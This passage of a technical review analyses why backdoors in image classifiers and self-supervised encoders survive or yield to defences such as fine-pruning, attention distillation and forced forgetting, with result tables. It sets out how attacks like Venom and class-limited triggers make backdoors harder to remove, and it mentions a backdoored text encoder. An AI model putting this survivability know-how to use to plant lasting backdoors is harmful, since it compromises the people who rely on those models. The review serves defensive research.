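| Patch fitted to the network (TrojanNN) | 67.5° | 75.2° | 1.00 |
| Varying patch (Dynamic) | 67.6° | 73.8° | 0.99 |
| Learned noise (LIRA) | 62.4° | 72.8° | 1.00 |
| Blend | 60.8° | 72.6° | 1.00 |
| Sinusoidal (SIG) | 59.2° | 72.2° | 0.77 |
| Different patch for each image (Input-aware) | 60.6° | 70.7° | 0.99 |
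| Different noise for each image (Invisible) | 62.4° | 70.0° | 1.00 |
| Warp (WaNet) | 62.3° | 65.4° | 0.82 |
| Learned filter (DFST) | 58.9° | 64.5° | 0.79 |
| Photo filter (Instagram) | 63.5° | 62.4° | 0.82 |
| Reflection | 54.5° | 61.0° | 0.88 |
| Composite | 40.0° | 43.0° | 0.68 |
| None (clean model) | 31.1° | 42.3° | 0.47 |

The share of a clean training step that lies along the backdoor gradient is about 0.19 for the patch, 0.42 for the warp, 0.48 for the reflection and 0.73 for the composite trigger. All but one of the angles between the clean and backdoor gradients grew between epochs 10 and 100, so the two tasks usually became more separate.

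The last row is for a clean model, which has no backdoor task, and Zhang and colleagues do not explain which gradients they compared there. If they compared two batches of ordinary images, the gradients for the composite trigger and the main task are about as close to each other as the gradients for two ordinary batches.

The angle can miss overlap because it compares average gradients. If half of the clean images push a weight up and the other half push it down by the same amount, their average gradient for that weight is zero, even though every image affects it. The persistence theorems depend on overlaps between individual images, which the average does not reveal.

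The angle also depends on the network. With the same patch trigger, Zhang and colleagues measured 59.7 degrees in a network with four convolutional layers and 76.2 degrees in one with eight. Replacing ResNet-18's activation function with a smoother one, Softplus, lowered the angle from 78.8 to 47.1 degrees.

Repeated measurements on the same kind of network can differ. Zhang and colleagues twice put the warp trigger on 10% of the training images and gave those images the ordinary target label. The angle was 59.8 degrees in one experiment and 73.8 in the other. Most triggers in the table differ by less than this 14-degree gap, so their exact order means little. The composite trigger is an exception, because its angle is 18 degrees lower than any other.

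### Triggers made of ordinary features

The composite trigger has a small angle because it combines two familiar objects, and the network can recognise it using the features it already needs for each object separately. The network only has to learn that the combination means the target class. A patch, by contrast, is a new pattern with no other use, and the network can learn a separate shortcut for it.

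The composite trigger also shows why the measures can differ. It has a small gradient angle because its features are ordinary, but a large backdoor distance because its images are very unusual. Tang and colleagues' best detector identified composite backdoors on CIFAR-10 with 100% accuracy. Another detector, which looks for small triggers, reached only 57%, where guessing would score 50%.

### Backdoors limited to one class

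An attacker can also make an ordinary patch depend on the main task. Zhang and colleagues trained networks in which the trigger worked on images from one source class and had almost no effect on images from other classes. To classify patched cats as frogs but patched dogs as dogs, such a network has to detect both the patch and the cat, and it already has features for recognising cats.

Zhang and colleagues then tried to remove these backdoors with neural attention distillation (NAD). NAD fine-tunes a copy of the network on clean data, then trains the original to match the copy's attention maps, which show where in an image the copy's layers respond most. The table gives the angle before the defence and the ASR after it. For backdoors limited to one class, the ASR is the share of triggered images from that class that the network assigns the target label.

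| Source and target | Patch | Blend | Warp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every class to one target | 79.0°, 0.78% | 72.8°, 0.01% | 59.8°, 4.61% |
| Aeroplane to car | 50.3°, 11.89% | 52.2°, 22.17% | 53.3°, 10.55% |
| Cat to frog | 49.4°, 43.09% | 50.0°, 33.41% | 50.0°, 13.27% |
| Horse to truck | 46.9°, 11.51% | 51.3°, 5.51% | 50.5°, 8.65% |

Limiting the patch to cats cut the angle from 79 to 49 degrees and raised the remaining attack success rate (ASR) from under 1% to 43%. With fine-pruning, the remaining ASR similarly rose from 0.98% to 50.12%. The backdoors limited to one class started slightly weaker, with an ASR of 89% to 96% before any defence, so initial strength cannot explain their higher remaining ASR.

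This is the most direct evidence that dependence on the main task makes removal harder, because the trigger, dataset and type of network stayed the same. But it does not show that the angle itself is responsible. The horse-to-truck patch had the smallest angle of the nine limited backdoors, yet NAD removed it about as well as the aeroplane-to-car patch. Across all nine, the angle and the remaining ASR correlated at only about −0.2. The choice of classes seems to matter more, since cat to frog was the hardest pair for every trigger. CIFAR-10 networks usually classify cats least accurately, which may be part of the reason, though Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

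To limit the backdoor to one class, the researchers also had to train the network on triggered images from other classes with their correct labels. This difference in training could have changed how the network stored the backdoor, apart from any effect on the angle.

### Targets with low confidence

Classifiers normally learn to give the correct label a probability close to 1. Zhang and colleagues trained some backdoors to choose the target class with less confidence. For the patch, the average confidence fell from 0.99 to 0.68, the angle fell from 78.6 to 66.4 degrees, and the ASR before any defence stayed at 100%. After NAD, the ASR was 17.81%, compared with 1.81% for the full-confidence backdoor.

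Zhang and colleagues suggest that training for high confidence encourages the network to learn a simple shortcut, while a softer target makes it use more complex features. Their results for other triggers support only part of this. With the blend trigger, the angle fell by 16 degrees, but NAD still reduced the ASR to 1.53%. With the patch at an intermediate confidence of 0.93, the angle fell by less than one degree, yet the remaining ASR rose to 8.74%. The size of the change in angle therefore doesn't reliably indicate how hard a backdoor is to remove.

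The patch result is also surprising because a less confident backdoor has a narrower margin, which should make it easier to remove. Some other factor must have outweighed the effect of the narrower margin.

### Sending the trigger through the main task's neurons

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested overlap in representations more directly in *A general approach to enhance the survivability of backdoor attacks*. Their method, Venom, trains backdoors so that triggered images activate neurons that the main task uses to recognise the target class. They applied it to eight existing attacks and then tried eight defences. The table shows the average ASR after each defence for VGG19, another common image network, on CIFAR-10.

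| Defence | Original attacks | With Venom |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 31.77% | 77.21% |
| Attention distillation (NAD) | 38.15% | 74.86% |
| Adversarial unlearning (I-BAU) | 28.47% | 55.13% |
| Trigger reconstruction (NC) | 37.67% | 89.58% |
| Fine-pruning | 43.06% | 78.79% |
| Pruning by activation statistics (BNP) | 77.48% | 82.46% |
| Pruning by sensitivity (CLP) | 55.22% | 55.11% |
| Added filtering layer (NPD) | 22.24% | 55.11% |
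| Average | 41.76% | 71.03% |

After the defences, clean accuracy was almost the same for the original attacks (88.70%) and those with Venom (88.18%). Before any defence, the average attack success rate was about 94% for both.

One attack made the network rely so heavily on the trigger that it recognised only 1% of ordinary images in the target class. Fine-tuning raised that figure to 88% and cut the attack success rate from 99% to 27%. With Venom, accuracy on the target class also recovered, but the attack success rate settled at 86%. Repairing the main task did little to weaken the backdoor when the two used the same neurons.

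Sensitivity pruning had the same average result with and without Venom, but individual cases differed. For the original patch backdoor, it left an ASR of 34% and a clean accuracy of 89%. With Venom, pruning reduced the ASR to 3% but also reduced clean accuracy from 90% to 73%. It removed the backdoor only by damaging the main task, as one would expect if the two share neurons.

It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from using the main task's most important neurons. Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment with randomly chosen neurons from the same layer and compared the results using a survivability score, which combines the remaining ASR with the change in accuracy. The score was 41 for the original attacks, 59 with random neurons and 70 with the important ones, so about three-fifths of the improvement did not depend on which neurons were used. The main task probably uses many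 of the random neurons too, so this does not rule out overlap as the cause.

### How far can the overlap go?

Greater overlap does not always help the attacker. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) tests a defence for models that describe images in words. The defence uses angles to distinguish backdoor directions from clean ones, then removes the backdoor ones. In one test, it reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 0%, while a standard score for caption quality fell only from 124.37 to 123.52. Any angle threshold from 30 to 70 degrees worked equally well.

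The researchers then let an attacker who knew about the defence train the backdoor to align with the clean directions. When this requirement was strict enough, the backdoor failed even before any defence was applied, with an attack success rate of at most 5.5%. A backdoor has to make the model treat triggered and ordinary inputs differently, so that difference has to exist somewhere in the model.

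Small repairs to image classifiers also suggest that the overlap between the trigger and the main task is often incomplete. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) describes a repair that trains only 8,000 to 16,000 added parameters, whereas defences that adjust the whole model change 8 to 87 million. When the method had correctly identified the target class, the repair left a median attack success rate of 9.7% and preserved clean accuracy better than the other methods tested. NAD and adversarial unlearning cut accuracy to 64.5% and 54.6% in the same tests. In most of these models, the small repair could undo the backdoor without much harm to the main task, but it worked less well on a minority, mainly those with large triggers.

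### Why two theories seem to disagree

Zhang and colleagues infer from the persistence theorems that clean training should weaken a backdoor that overlaps heavily with the main task. Tang and colleagues argue the reverse: fine-tuning should be less effective when the backdoor task is similar to the main task. Their argument uses task drift, the total difference between the outputs of the backdoored model and a clean one. For m images and L classes, they derive

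task drift ≥ α × √(m × L) ÷ β

where α is the backdoor distance divided by the share of images that the backdoor can affect, and β is the poisoning ratio. A small distance makes the right-hand side small, and Tang and colleagues conclude that the network may not forget the backdoor completely.

The two results are compatible because each sets a limit in only one direction. Zhang and colleagues' upper bound does not show that a large overlap weakens a backdoor. Tang and colleagues' lower bound requires a large drift when the distance is large, but also allows a large drift when the distance is small. Neither theorem shows whether similar tasks are easy or hard to separate.

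Task drift also measures how far apart the two models are, not whether fine-tuning can turn one into the other. A small drift could suggest that the backdoor is easier to remove, because the outputs need to change less. Tang and colleagues did not test their conclusion with removal experiments and called for further study.

The two papers also measure different kinds of similarity. The composite trigger has both a large gradient overlap and a large backdoor distance, so each paper's reasoning suggests that clean training should erase it. But in Zhang and colleagues' tests, its attack success rate was 91% after fine-pruning and 94% after neural attention distillation (NAD).

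### Does overlap protect against one kind of defence and not another?

One way to reconcile the evidence is to distinguish passive forgetting from selective removal. In passive forgetting, the defender trains on clean data and hopes this disturbs the backdoor. A backdoor that overlaps little with the main task should survive, because clean training does not touch it. In selective removal, the defender tries to find the parts of the network that the backdoor uses and change only those. Heavy overlap should protect the backdoor here, because the main task needs the same parts.

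The evidence on passive forgetting only partly fits this account. In the two-stage experiment, the patch started at an angle of about 71 degrees and survived 100 epochs of clean training. But in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, plain fine-tuning cut the ASR of an ordinary patch from 95% to 6%, while the ASR of a blend trigger was still 86% afterward. Zhang and colleagues measured fairly similar angles for the two triggers, although in a different network. A low overlap may protect a backdoor from small weight changes but not from large ones, as the effect of the learning rate on fine-tuning also suggests.

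Venom raised the average ASR after plain fine-tuning from 32% to 77%, which is evidence against another implication of the account, that high overlap should leave a backdoor exposed to passive forgetting. Clean training may have reinforced these backdoors, as it can when the two tasks' gradients point in similar directions. But Zhao and colleagues measured shared activations rather than gradient angles, so they did not test this explanation directly.

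The idea that overlap hinders selective removal has more support. Fine-pruning and NAD both had trouble removing the composite trigger and several of the backdoors limited to one class, and removing the patch with Venom greatly reduced accuracy. But overlap cannot be the only obstacle. On CIFAR-10, the blend, sinusoidal and learned-noise triggers all had angles between 72 and 73 degrees, yet NAD reduced the blend trigger's ASR to 2% and left the sinusoidal trigger at 96% and the learned noise at 100%. On German traffic signs, NAD reduced the learned noise's ASR to 0.02%.

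Some backdoors with small angles were easy to remove, even when their representations were hard to tell apart from those of the main task. Zhang and colleagues trained models with warp backdoors while constraining the activations or weights to stay close to those of a clean model. The strictest constraints lowered the angle to between 54 and 56 degrees, but NAD still cut the ASR to below 4%. With a slightly weaker constraint, a detector that looks for separate clusters of representations found none of the triggered images, yet NAD reduced the ASR to about 1%.

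This last result is hard to reconcile with Venom, which also made a backdoored model's activations resemble a clean model's but did make removal harder. One difference is that Venom matched triggered images to ordinary images of the target class, which may have tied the backdoor to features that the main task needed. The two groups also used different networks, and Venom's benefit was smaller on a network similar to ResNet-18, where the survivability score rose from 37 to 54. To find out which difference matters, researchers would need to run both kinds of training on the same network, with the same defences, and measure the overlap in both activations and gradients.

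## Why is entanglement stronger in self-supervised models?

Venom made backdoors harder to remove by tying triggered images to ordinary images of the target class. An attacker who poisons the training data of a self-supervised model has to rely on a similar tie, because these models learn from images without labels. The attacker can't add the trigger to a picture of a dog and label it an aeroplane, so the trigger has to become linked to the target class through that class's own features.

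### Learning without labels

Contrastive learning is a common kind of self-supervised training. It trains an encoder, the part of a network that turns an image into a representation. The training program makes two altered views of each image, for example by cropping and blurring it. The encoder learns to give these two views similar representations and different images dissimilar ones. A user can then use labelled images to train a small classifier on top of the encoder.

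SimCLR, one contrastive method, uses this loss:

loss = −log [e^(s⁺/τ) ÷ (e^(s⁺/τ) + sum of e^(s⁻/τ))]

Here s⁺ is the similarity between the two views of an image, each s⁻ is the similarity to a different image, and τ is a constant, often 0.5. If the two views have a similarity of 0.9 and two other images have similarities of 0.1, the loss is 0.34. If the other images also had similarities of 0.9, the loss would be 1.10.

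MoCo uses a similar loss but compares each image with a large store of earlier representations. BYOL trains one network to predict the representation that a second, slowly changing network gives to the other view of the same image, and it makes no comparisons with other images.

### Why the backdoor needs ordinary features

In supervised training, a network can fit a poisoned image by detecting the trigger alone, because the label links the trigger to the target class. Li, Pang and colleagues (2023) argue in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* that a contrastive backdoor must link poisoned images both to each other and to clean images of the target class. Suppose some aeroplane photographs contain a trigger. The shared trigger links these photographs to each other, while their aeroplane features keep them close to clean aeroplanes in the model's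 representation space. When a user's classifier later learns to label that region "aeroplane", a photograph of a dog with the trigger may fall inside it. Without the aeroplane features, the poisoned photographs could form a separate region with no connection to the target class.

The dog's own features also have to lose their influence. Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, split a triggered image's representation into a part of length α that points towards the target class and a perpendicular remainder of length r. Its cosine similarity to the target class is

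α ÷ √(α² + r²)

When α is 0.6 and r is 0.8, the similarity is 0.6. Reducing r to 0.2 with α unchanged raises the similarity to 0.95. Earlier attacks may often have been weak because the image's original content still dominated its representation.

### Measuring the overlap

Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 encoders with SimCLR, BYOL and MoCo on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, a 100-class set of larger photographs. They poisoned 1% of the training data. For comparison, they trained supervised networks for fewer epochs so that both groups had similar clean accuracy. The contrastive results below are for a trigger that changes an image's frequency content. The last column gives the range for three supervised attacks with different triggers.

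| Dataset | SimCLR ASR | BYOL ASR | MoCo ASR | Supervised ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.3% | 61.5% | 89.1% | 31.5–99.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 98.1% | 82.5% | 88.8% | 83.7–99.7% |
| ImageNet-100 | 42.4% | 45.1% | 48.1% | 84.2–98.4% |

To measure overlap in the representations, they defined an entanglement ratio. They mixed equal numbers of images from every class and added the same number of poisoned images as an extra class. Then they took separate clean images from the target class and found the k nearest neighbours of each in the mixture:

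entanglement ratio for class c = average of (neighbours that belong to c) ÷ k

For MoCo on CIFAR-100, about 31% of the neighbours were poisoned images, and roughly the same share came from the target class. If neighbours were chosen at random from 101 equal groups, about 1% would come from each. In the supervised networks, poisoned images were no closer to the target class than images from unrelated classes were.

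There are two reasons to be cautious about the CIFAR-100 figure. One per cent of that training set is 500 images, the size of the whole target class. If all the poisoned images came from that class, the encoder saw few or no target-class images without the trigger, which could have increased the overlap. The stated sample of 800 images per class also cannot apply directly to CIFAR-100, which has only 600 per class. But the ratio was also high on CIFAR-10, where 500 poisoned images are only a tenth of the class. Li and colleagues found similar overlap on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR in three other networks (ResNet-50, ShuffleNet and MobileNet).

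### From early layers to late ones

Li and colleagues also cut a SimCLR encoder off at different depths and trained a classifier on the output of each shortened version. ResNet-18 has four stages, each with two blocks of layers.

| Last block kept | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 2, block 1 | 64.5% | 15.2% |
| Stage 3, block 2 | 72.1% | 54.2% |
| Stage 4, block 1 | 79.3% | 82.3% |
| Stage 4, block 2 | 83.1% | 86.4% |

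The researchers conclude that the network develops the trigger features and the ordinary features together. However, both scores could rise even if the two tasks used separate neurons in the later layers. The entanglement ratios are stronger evidence because poisoned and target-class images were close together at several depths.

### When a stronger trigger works less well

If a contrastive backdoor depends on ordinary features, a trigger that hides them should fail. Li and colleagues tested this by making the trigger stronger. In supervised training, the attack success rate (ASR) quickly rose to about 100% and stayed there. In contrastive training, it rose and then fell sharply, and the entanglement ratio followed a similar curve.

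They also estimated the mutual information between the representations of a triggered image and its clean original, which measures how much one reveals about the other. In the supervised case, it soon fell to its minimum while the attack kept working. The contrastive attack worked best while the triggered image's representation retained some information about the original.

Patches on CIFAR-10 images, which are 32 pixels wide, showed a similar rise and fall:

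| Patch width | SimCLR ASR | BYOL ASR | MoCo ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 9.8% | 10.7% | 9.7% |
| 5 pixels | 57.0% | 34.6% | 45.6% |
| 10 pixels | 0.1% | 65.6% | 64.3% |
| 15 pixels | 0.0% | 2.0% | 18.1% |
| 20 pixels | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

SimCLR's ASR for the 5-pixel patch was 57.0% in one set of results and 33.2% in another, but the drops at larger patch sizes are too big for this variation to explain. An ASR near zero is below the roughly 10% expected from random guessing, so the large patches were probably still affecting the representations, but moving the images somewhere other than the target class.

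### Finding poison by its training loss

Because supervised networks usually learn a backdoor early, a defender who controls training can look for examples whose loss falls unusually fast. Li, Koren and colleagues turned this into a defence in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021). For the first 20 of 100 epochs, the method pushes an example's loss back up whenever it falls below 0.5. This keeps the loss of most clean examples near that level, while many poisoned examples still drop below it. The defender then isolates the 1% of examples with the lowest loss and trains the network to minimise

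(average loss on the other examples) − (average loss on the isolated examples)

The minus sign makes the network unlearn the isolated examples. If 10% of the dataset is poisoned, at least nine-tenths of the poisoned images remain among the other examples. The method can still work because all the poisoned images share the same link between trigger and label, and a small sample is enough to break it. Across ten supervised attacks on CIFAR-10, the average ASR fell from 97.73% to 7.69%, while clean accuracy rose from 83.55% to 84.76%. The composite trigger was the hardest to remove, and its ASR fell only to 29.81%.

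Li, Pang and colleagues tried the isolation step on both kinds of training. The table shows the share of all poisoned CIFAR-10 images that the step found.

| Share of dataset isolated | Supervised | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92.8% | 2.4% |
| 5% | 99.4% | 39.6% |
| 10% | 99.8% | 56.0% |
| 20% | 99.8% | 63.6% |

At the 1% setting, the defender isolates about 500 images. About 464 of them were poisoned in the supervised case, compared with 12 in the contrastive case. A patch trigger gave similar results, with detection rates of 93.6% for supervised learning and 0.8% for contrastive learning. Isolating more images helps less than the table suggests, because at 5% only about 8% of the isolated contrastive images were poisoned, and unlearning the whole set would mostly damage the main task.

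The method failed because the losses on poisoned and clean images fell at similar rates. The contrastive loss may be part of the reason. SimCLR and MoCo train an encoder to tell images apart, and a trigger shared by many images does little to help with that. The loss on poisoned images could therefore stay high even after the encoder had learned the trigger. When Li and colleagues added labels and fine-tuned a poisoned encoder together with its classifier, the loss on poisoned images again fell much faster than the loss on clean ones.

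This defence can also fail without entanglement. In *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues froze a clean self-supervised encoder and trained only a classifier on poisoned traffic-sign data. With either a patch or a blend trigger, none of the 392 images in the lowest-loss 1% were poisoned. The encoder already had useful features for ordinary images, so the classifier could learn those images at least as quickly as the poisoned ones.

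### Pruning and signs of separation

Fine-pruning also worked better on the supervised network than on the contrastive ones. In the supervised network, Li and colleagues reduced the ASR to zero by deleting about 240 neurons from the layer before the classifier, with an acceptable loss of accuracy. In the contrastive networks, accuracy and ASR fell together, and removing the backdoor required deleting almost all the neurons.

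Sensitivity pruning worked better. This method uses only the network's weights to find the channels that could react most strongly to a change in their input. With a suitable threshold, it reduced the contrastive ASR to 14.3% and kept clean accuracy at 80.4%. Thresholds from 2.2 to 3.0 worked, a much narrower range than the 1.8 to 6.5 that worked in the supervised case. In the 2025 experiments, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues found no threshold that gave both high accuracy and a low ASR for encoders that attackers had trained directly.

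Li and colleagues also found that triggered images formed a much denser cluster than any clean class. A density-based clustering method found 96.6% of the poisoned images but also discarded 10.2% of the clean ones. Retraining on the remaining data gave an ASR of 13.3% and a clean accuracy of 80.1%. With a stricter setting, the method missed about 100 poisoned images, and the ASR after retraining was 43.8%.

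Poisoned images can have a high entanglement ratio and still form a separate cluster, because the ratio only counts the poisoned images near clean aeroplanes. A tight group of poisoned images among the aeroplanes would appear in many of those counts, even though most of each poisoned image's nearest neighbours could also be poisoned. A high ratio therefore shows that the two groups are close together, but a defender may still be able to separate them.

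### Larger images and newer encoders

Li and colleagues tested defences only on CIFAR-10. In two of their three supervised attacks, the poisoned images also came from the target class and kept their correct labels. This made the comparison with contrastive training fairer, but supervised attacks more often relabel images from other classes. The third attack relabelled images, and the network learned that backdoor quickly too.

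Later tests suggest that the strength of a contrastive backdoor depends heavily on the training set-up. In 2025, Chen, Gui and colleagues tested a frequency-based trigger on ImageNet-100 and got an attack success rate of 0.1% to 4.7% across four contrastive methods. Their own, stronger attack reached 64.8% to 97.1%. Its poisoned images were also harder to detect in the larger dataset, with one detector's score falling from 0.96 on CIFAR-10 to 0.31 on ImageNet-100 (random guessing would score 0.5).

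They also found that stopping the backdoor conflicts directly with learning the main task. Contrastive training normally uses small random crops, which help the encoder learn ordinary features. These crops also help it learn the backdoor, because one view can show the trigger while the other shows the target object. Requiring each crop to cover at least 80% of the image reduced the ASR from 82.3% to 0.5%, but also reduced clean accuracy from 66.1% to 42.9%.

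*Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (Kuniyilh and Machacy, 2026), a review of the field, attributes the failure of supervised defences to "representation entanglement". Newer experiments show that the problem extends to larger models, though they do not isolate entanglement as the cause. *The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested seven backdoor attacks on a vision transformer trained with DINO, another self-supervised method, on ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes. The average attack success rate before any defence was 99.18%.

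Their defence compares the suspect encoder's representation of each input with those of two trusted encoders, then moves it towards what the trusted encoders would predict. This reduced the average ASR to 3.43% and raised accuracy on triggered images from 0.60% to 66.49%. It worked because the trusted encoders did not share the backdoor and could still recognise the image's ordinary content. The defence does not change the suspect encoder's weights, so the backdoor returns if a user stops running the defence.

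*Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) reports a backdoor outside image models, in E5, a text encoder that matches questions to relevant documents. After clean fine-tuning on 27,500 examples, the answer score rose from 53.99 to 55.51 on ordinary questions but barely changed on triggered ones, from 25.62 to 25.46. Deleting 30% of the weights before fine-tuning made little difference. The backdoor may have survived because it was strongly entangled, or because it lay in directions that the clean examples did not use.

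## Why do pruning, distillation and forced forgetting clear some backdoors and miss others?

A defender who has only clean images never sees the backdoor activate, so these defences depend on a guess about where it is or what will remove it. Pruning works if the backdoor has its own neurons. Distillation and forced forgetting change the whole network, and work if it forgets the backdoor more easily than the main task. Most of the experiments below date from before 2025.

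### Fine-pruning: deleting idle neurons

*BadNets* found that triggered images activated neurons that were dormant on clean images. From this, *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) concluded that the backdoor used spare capacity, which a defender could delete.

The defender runs clean images through the network and records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer. They then delete neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, and stop when clean accuracy has fallen by a set amount. Liu and colleagues saw three phases. The first neurons deleted responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs, so nothing changed. The next ones responded only to the trigger, and the attack success rate collapsed. Further pruning removed neurons used for the main task, and clean accuracy began to fall.

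With accuracy loss limited to 4%, pruning alone cut the attack success rate from 99% to 0% in face recognition, from 77% to 13% in speech recognition and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. The rate fell sharply only after the defender had deleted 68% to 82% of the pruned layer's neurons. A real defender cannot find that point without the trigger.

Liu and colleagues then broke their own defence with a backdoor that used the same neurons as the main task, so the pruning had no second phase to reach. To counter this, they fine-tuned the pruned network on clean images, which in the best case reduced the attack success rate to 0% with a 0.4% loss of accuracy.

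Combining pruning with fine-tuning can remove backdoors that either step alone would miss. Fine-tuning on clean images doesn't change the weights of a neuron that outputs zero on all of them, because the neuron receives no gradient. Pruning deletes such neurons, so any backdoor that remains has to use neurons that fine-tuning can change. But a well-trained network makes only small errors on clean images, so fine-tuning may not change those neurons enough to remove the backdoor.

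### Adversarial neuron pruning: deleting sensitive neurons

A backdoor neuron can be active on clean images. Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), which Wu and Wang introduced in 2021, targets neurons that are unusually sensitive to changes in their weights, rather than idle ones. The defender searches for small weight changes that raise the loss on clean images as much as possible. In a backdoored network, these changes can activate the backdoor without a trigger, so that the network gives clean images the target label.

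Each neuron also has a mask value between 0 and 1 that scales its weights. The defender adjusts the masks to minimise

α × (clean loss) + (1 − α) × (clean loss after the most harmful small change to the weights)

The first term preserves the main task, and the second lowers the masks of neurons that do a lot of damage when disturbed. The constant α sets the balance between them. The defender then deletes the neurons with the lowest masks.

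ANP should therefore fail if the backdoor is spread across so many neurons that none is especially sensitive, or if the sensitive neurons are also essential to the main task.

### Attention distillation: copying a cleaner teacher

Neural attention distillation (NAD) deletes nothing. The original network (the student) learns from a fine-tuned copy (the teacher) by minimising

(classification loss on clean images) + β × (difference between the student's and teacher's attention maps)

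The constant β sets how closely the student must follow the teacher.

The teacher is only a fine-tuned copy of the backdoored network, so NAD depends on fine-tuning having removed at least part of the backdoor. If fine-tuning barely affected it, the student learns to imitate a network that still has the backdoor. The maps also come from clean images, so they contain no direct information about how either network responds to the trigger. NAD can spread the effects of fine-tuning through the layers, but it has no separate way to find the backdoor.

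### Selective amnesia: forgetting everything first

Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Amnesia*, argue that fine-tuning is weak because a good model has so little left to correct. Their method, SEAM, gives the network something to correct by damaging it deliberately:

1. Take a small set of clean images, 0.1% of the size of the training data (50 images for CIFAR-10), and give each one a random wrong label.
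2. Train the network on these labels, drawing new ones in each epoch, until its accuracy falls below a threshold, which is 20% for ten classes.
3. Train it on other clean images with correct labels until it regains 97% of its original accuracy.

The wrong labels make the residuals large. Each label can be written as a list of ten numbers, with a 1 for the named class and 0 for the others. When the network is confident, the squared residual is close to 0 if the label matches its prediction and close to 2 if the label names another class. A network with 93% accuracy would misclassify three or four of 50 new images, so with correct labels the squared residuals would total about 7. The total would be about 100 if all 50 labels were wrong.

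Zhu, Tang and colleagues use the same straight-line approximation as the persistence theorems, but with the wrongly labelled images in place of clean ones. Low overlap still reduces the change in the triggered images' scores, but the large residuals increase it. A backdoor that overlaps only slightly with the main task can therefore survive ordinary fine-tuning but be vulnerable to training on wrong labels.

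They tested this on a VGG-16 network with a clean accuracy of 92% and an ASR of 99%. They trained it for one epoch on 1,000 clean images and varied the number with wrong labels from 100 to 1,000. As the number of wrong labels rose, clean accuracy and the ASR both fell almost to zero, with the ASR falling slightly faster.

### What the theory of SEAM leaves out

Zhu, Tang and colleagues prove that random wrong labels maximize the residual, and conclude that they also maximize forgetting. This does not quite follow, because the overlaps multiply the residuals. The pattern of the residuals across images therefore matters as well as their total size, and if the overlap is zero, no residual has any effect. The researchers acknowledge a practical version of this limit, saying that SEAM could fail if an attacker put the backdoor in a completely separate network that takes over when the trigger appears.

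A deeper problem is that the recovery step can undo the forgetting step's effect on the backdoor. The earlier two-weight model, with weights (1.2, 5), gives the clean input (1, 0) a score of 1.2. Suppose the forgetting step trains that score towards −1 instead of the correct value of 1. The residual is then −2.2 instead of −0.2, and the effect of the trigger (0.6, 0.8) falls from 4.72 to 3.4. But recovery returns the first weight to 1, which raises the trigger's effect to 4.6, the same value that ordinary fine-tuning would have produced.

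A second theorem in *Selective Amnesia* is meant to rule this out. It shows that recovery has more effect on images that resemble the recovery data, so recovery should restore the main task and leave the backdoor forgotten. But the forgetting step also uses clean images, so it hardly disturbs the backdoor if triggered images have little in common with clean ones. If they have a lot in common, recovery can bring the backdoor back. In the linear model, forgetting has a lasting effect only in directions present in the forgetting images and absent from the recovery images.

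SEAM's success therefore probably depends on the network leaving the region where the approximation holds. Zhu, Tang and colleagues found that forgetting changed the early layers of a VGG-16 network little and the layers near the output most. In their account, forgetting breaks the path from the trigger's features to the target label. The network can then relearn the main task quickly from its surviving early features, and nothing in the clean images leads it to rebuild the trigger's path. This also fits the fine-tuning experiments in which a higher learning rate removed backdoors that a lower one had left in place.

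### How well forced forgetting works

SEAM needs far less clean data than NAD. Zhu, Tang and colleagues compare the two by fidelity, defined as

fidelity = (clean accuracy after the defence − ASR after the defence) ÷ (clean accuracy before the defence)

A perfect repair scores 100%. The table shows their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, against an attack that merges a small trigger-detecting network into the main one.

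| Clean data, as a share of the training set | SEAM | NAD |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96.21% | 81.24% |
| 1% | 89.04% | 56.35% |
| 0.1% | 85.04% | 18.61% |

Continued training on the 10% set without a forgetting step scored only 40.11%. Low fidelity can come from either a high ASR or a damaged main task, and these figures do not show which is the cause.

SEAM also did well on networks from TrojAI, a US government competition for detecting backdoors. On image classifiers from one round, with clean data equal to 0.1% of the training set, SEAM's fidelity averaged about 90%, compared with 71% for fine-pruning.

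SEAM was less successful when the backdoor resembled the main task. One attack trains the network to represent triggered and clean images similarly. After SEAM, this attack still succeeded 22% to 23% of the time on four kinds of network, although clean accuracy had recovered to about 90%.

The researchers also tested "natural" backdoors, which nobody plants. They searched ordinary CIFAR-10 networks for a pattern that pushed images into one class, and found patterns that worked on 72% to 85% of images. SEAM reduced this only to between 43% and 60%. These patterns must rely on something the network learned from ordinary training, so relearning the main task may well restore them. Recovery on images from outside the training set worked better, reducing the success rate to between 29% and 34%.

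The recovery images also have to be clean. With one triggered image among 5,000, average fidelity fell from 98.2% to 95.2%, and with 50 it fell to 65%.

### Unlearning as a way to find suspects

*Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2024) also damages the network on purpose, but does so to find suspicious neurons. Its method, ULRL (short for "unlearn and relearn"), trains the network to raise its loss on correctly labelled clean images until its accuracy on them drops below 20%. The defender then measures how much each final-layer neuron's weights have changed, flags the outliers and restores the original network.

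The reasoning is that training of this kind leaves open which wrong answers the network gives. In a backdoored network, training may easily produce wrong answers by strengthening the existing route to the target class, so the weights on that route should change most. SEAM's random labels spread the wrong answers across all classes, which may be why its forgetting step weakens the backdoor instead.

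The defender then replaces the flagged neurons' weights with random values and fine-tunes the whole network to minimise

(classification loss) + α × (sum of the cosine similarities between each flagged neuron's new and original weights)

The second term pushes each flagged neuron away from its old direction, and ideally to the opposite one.

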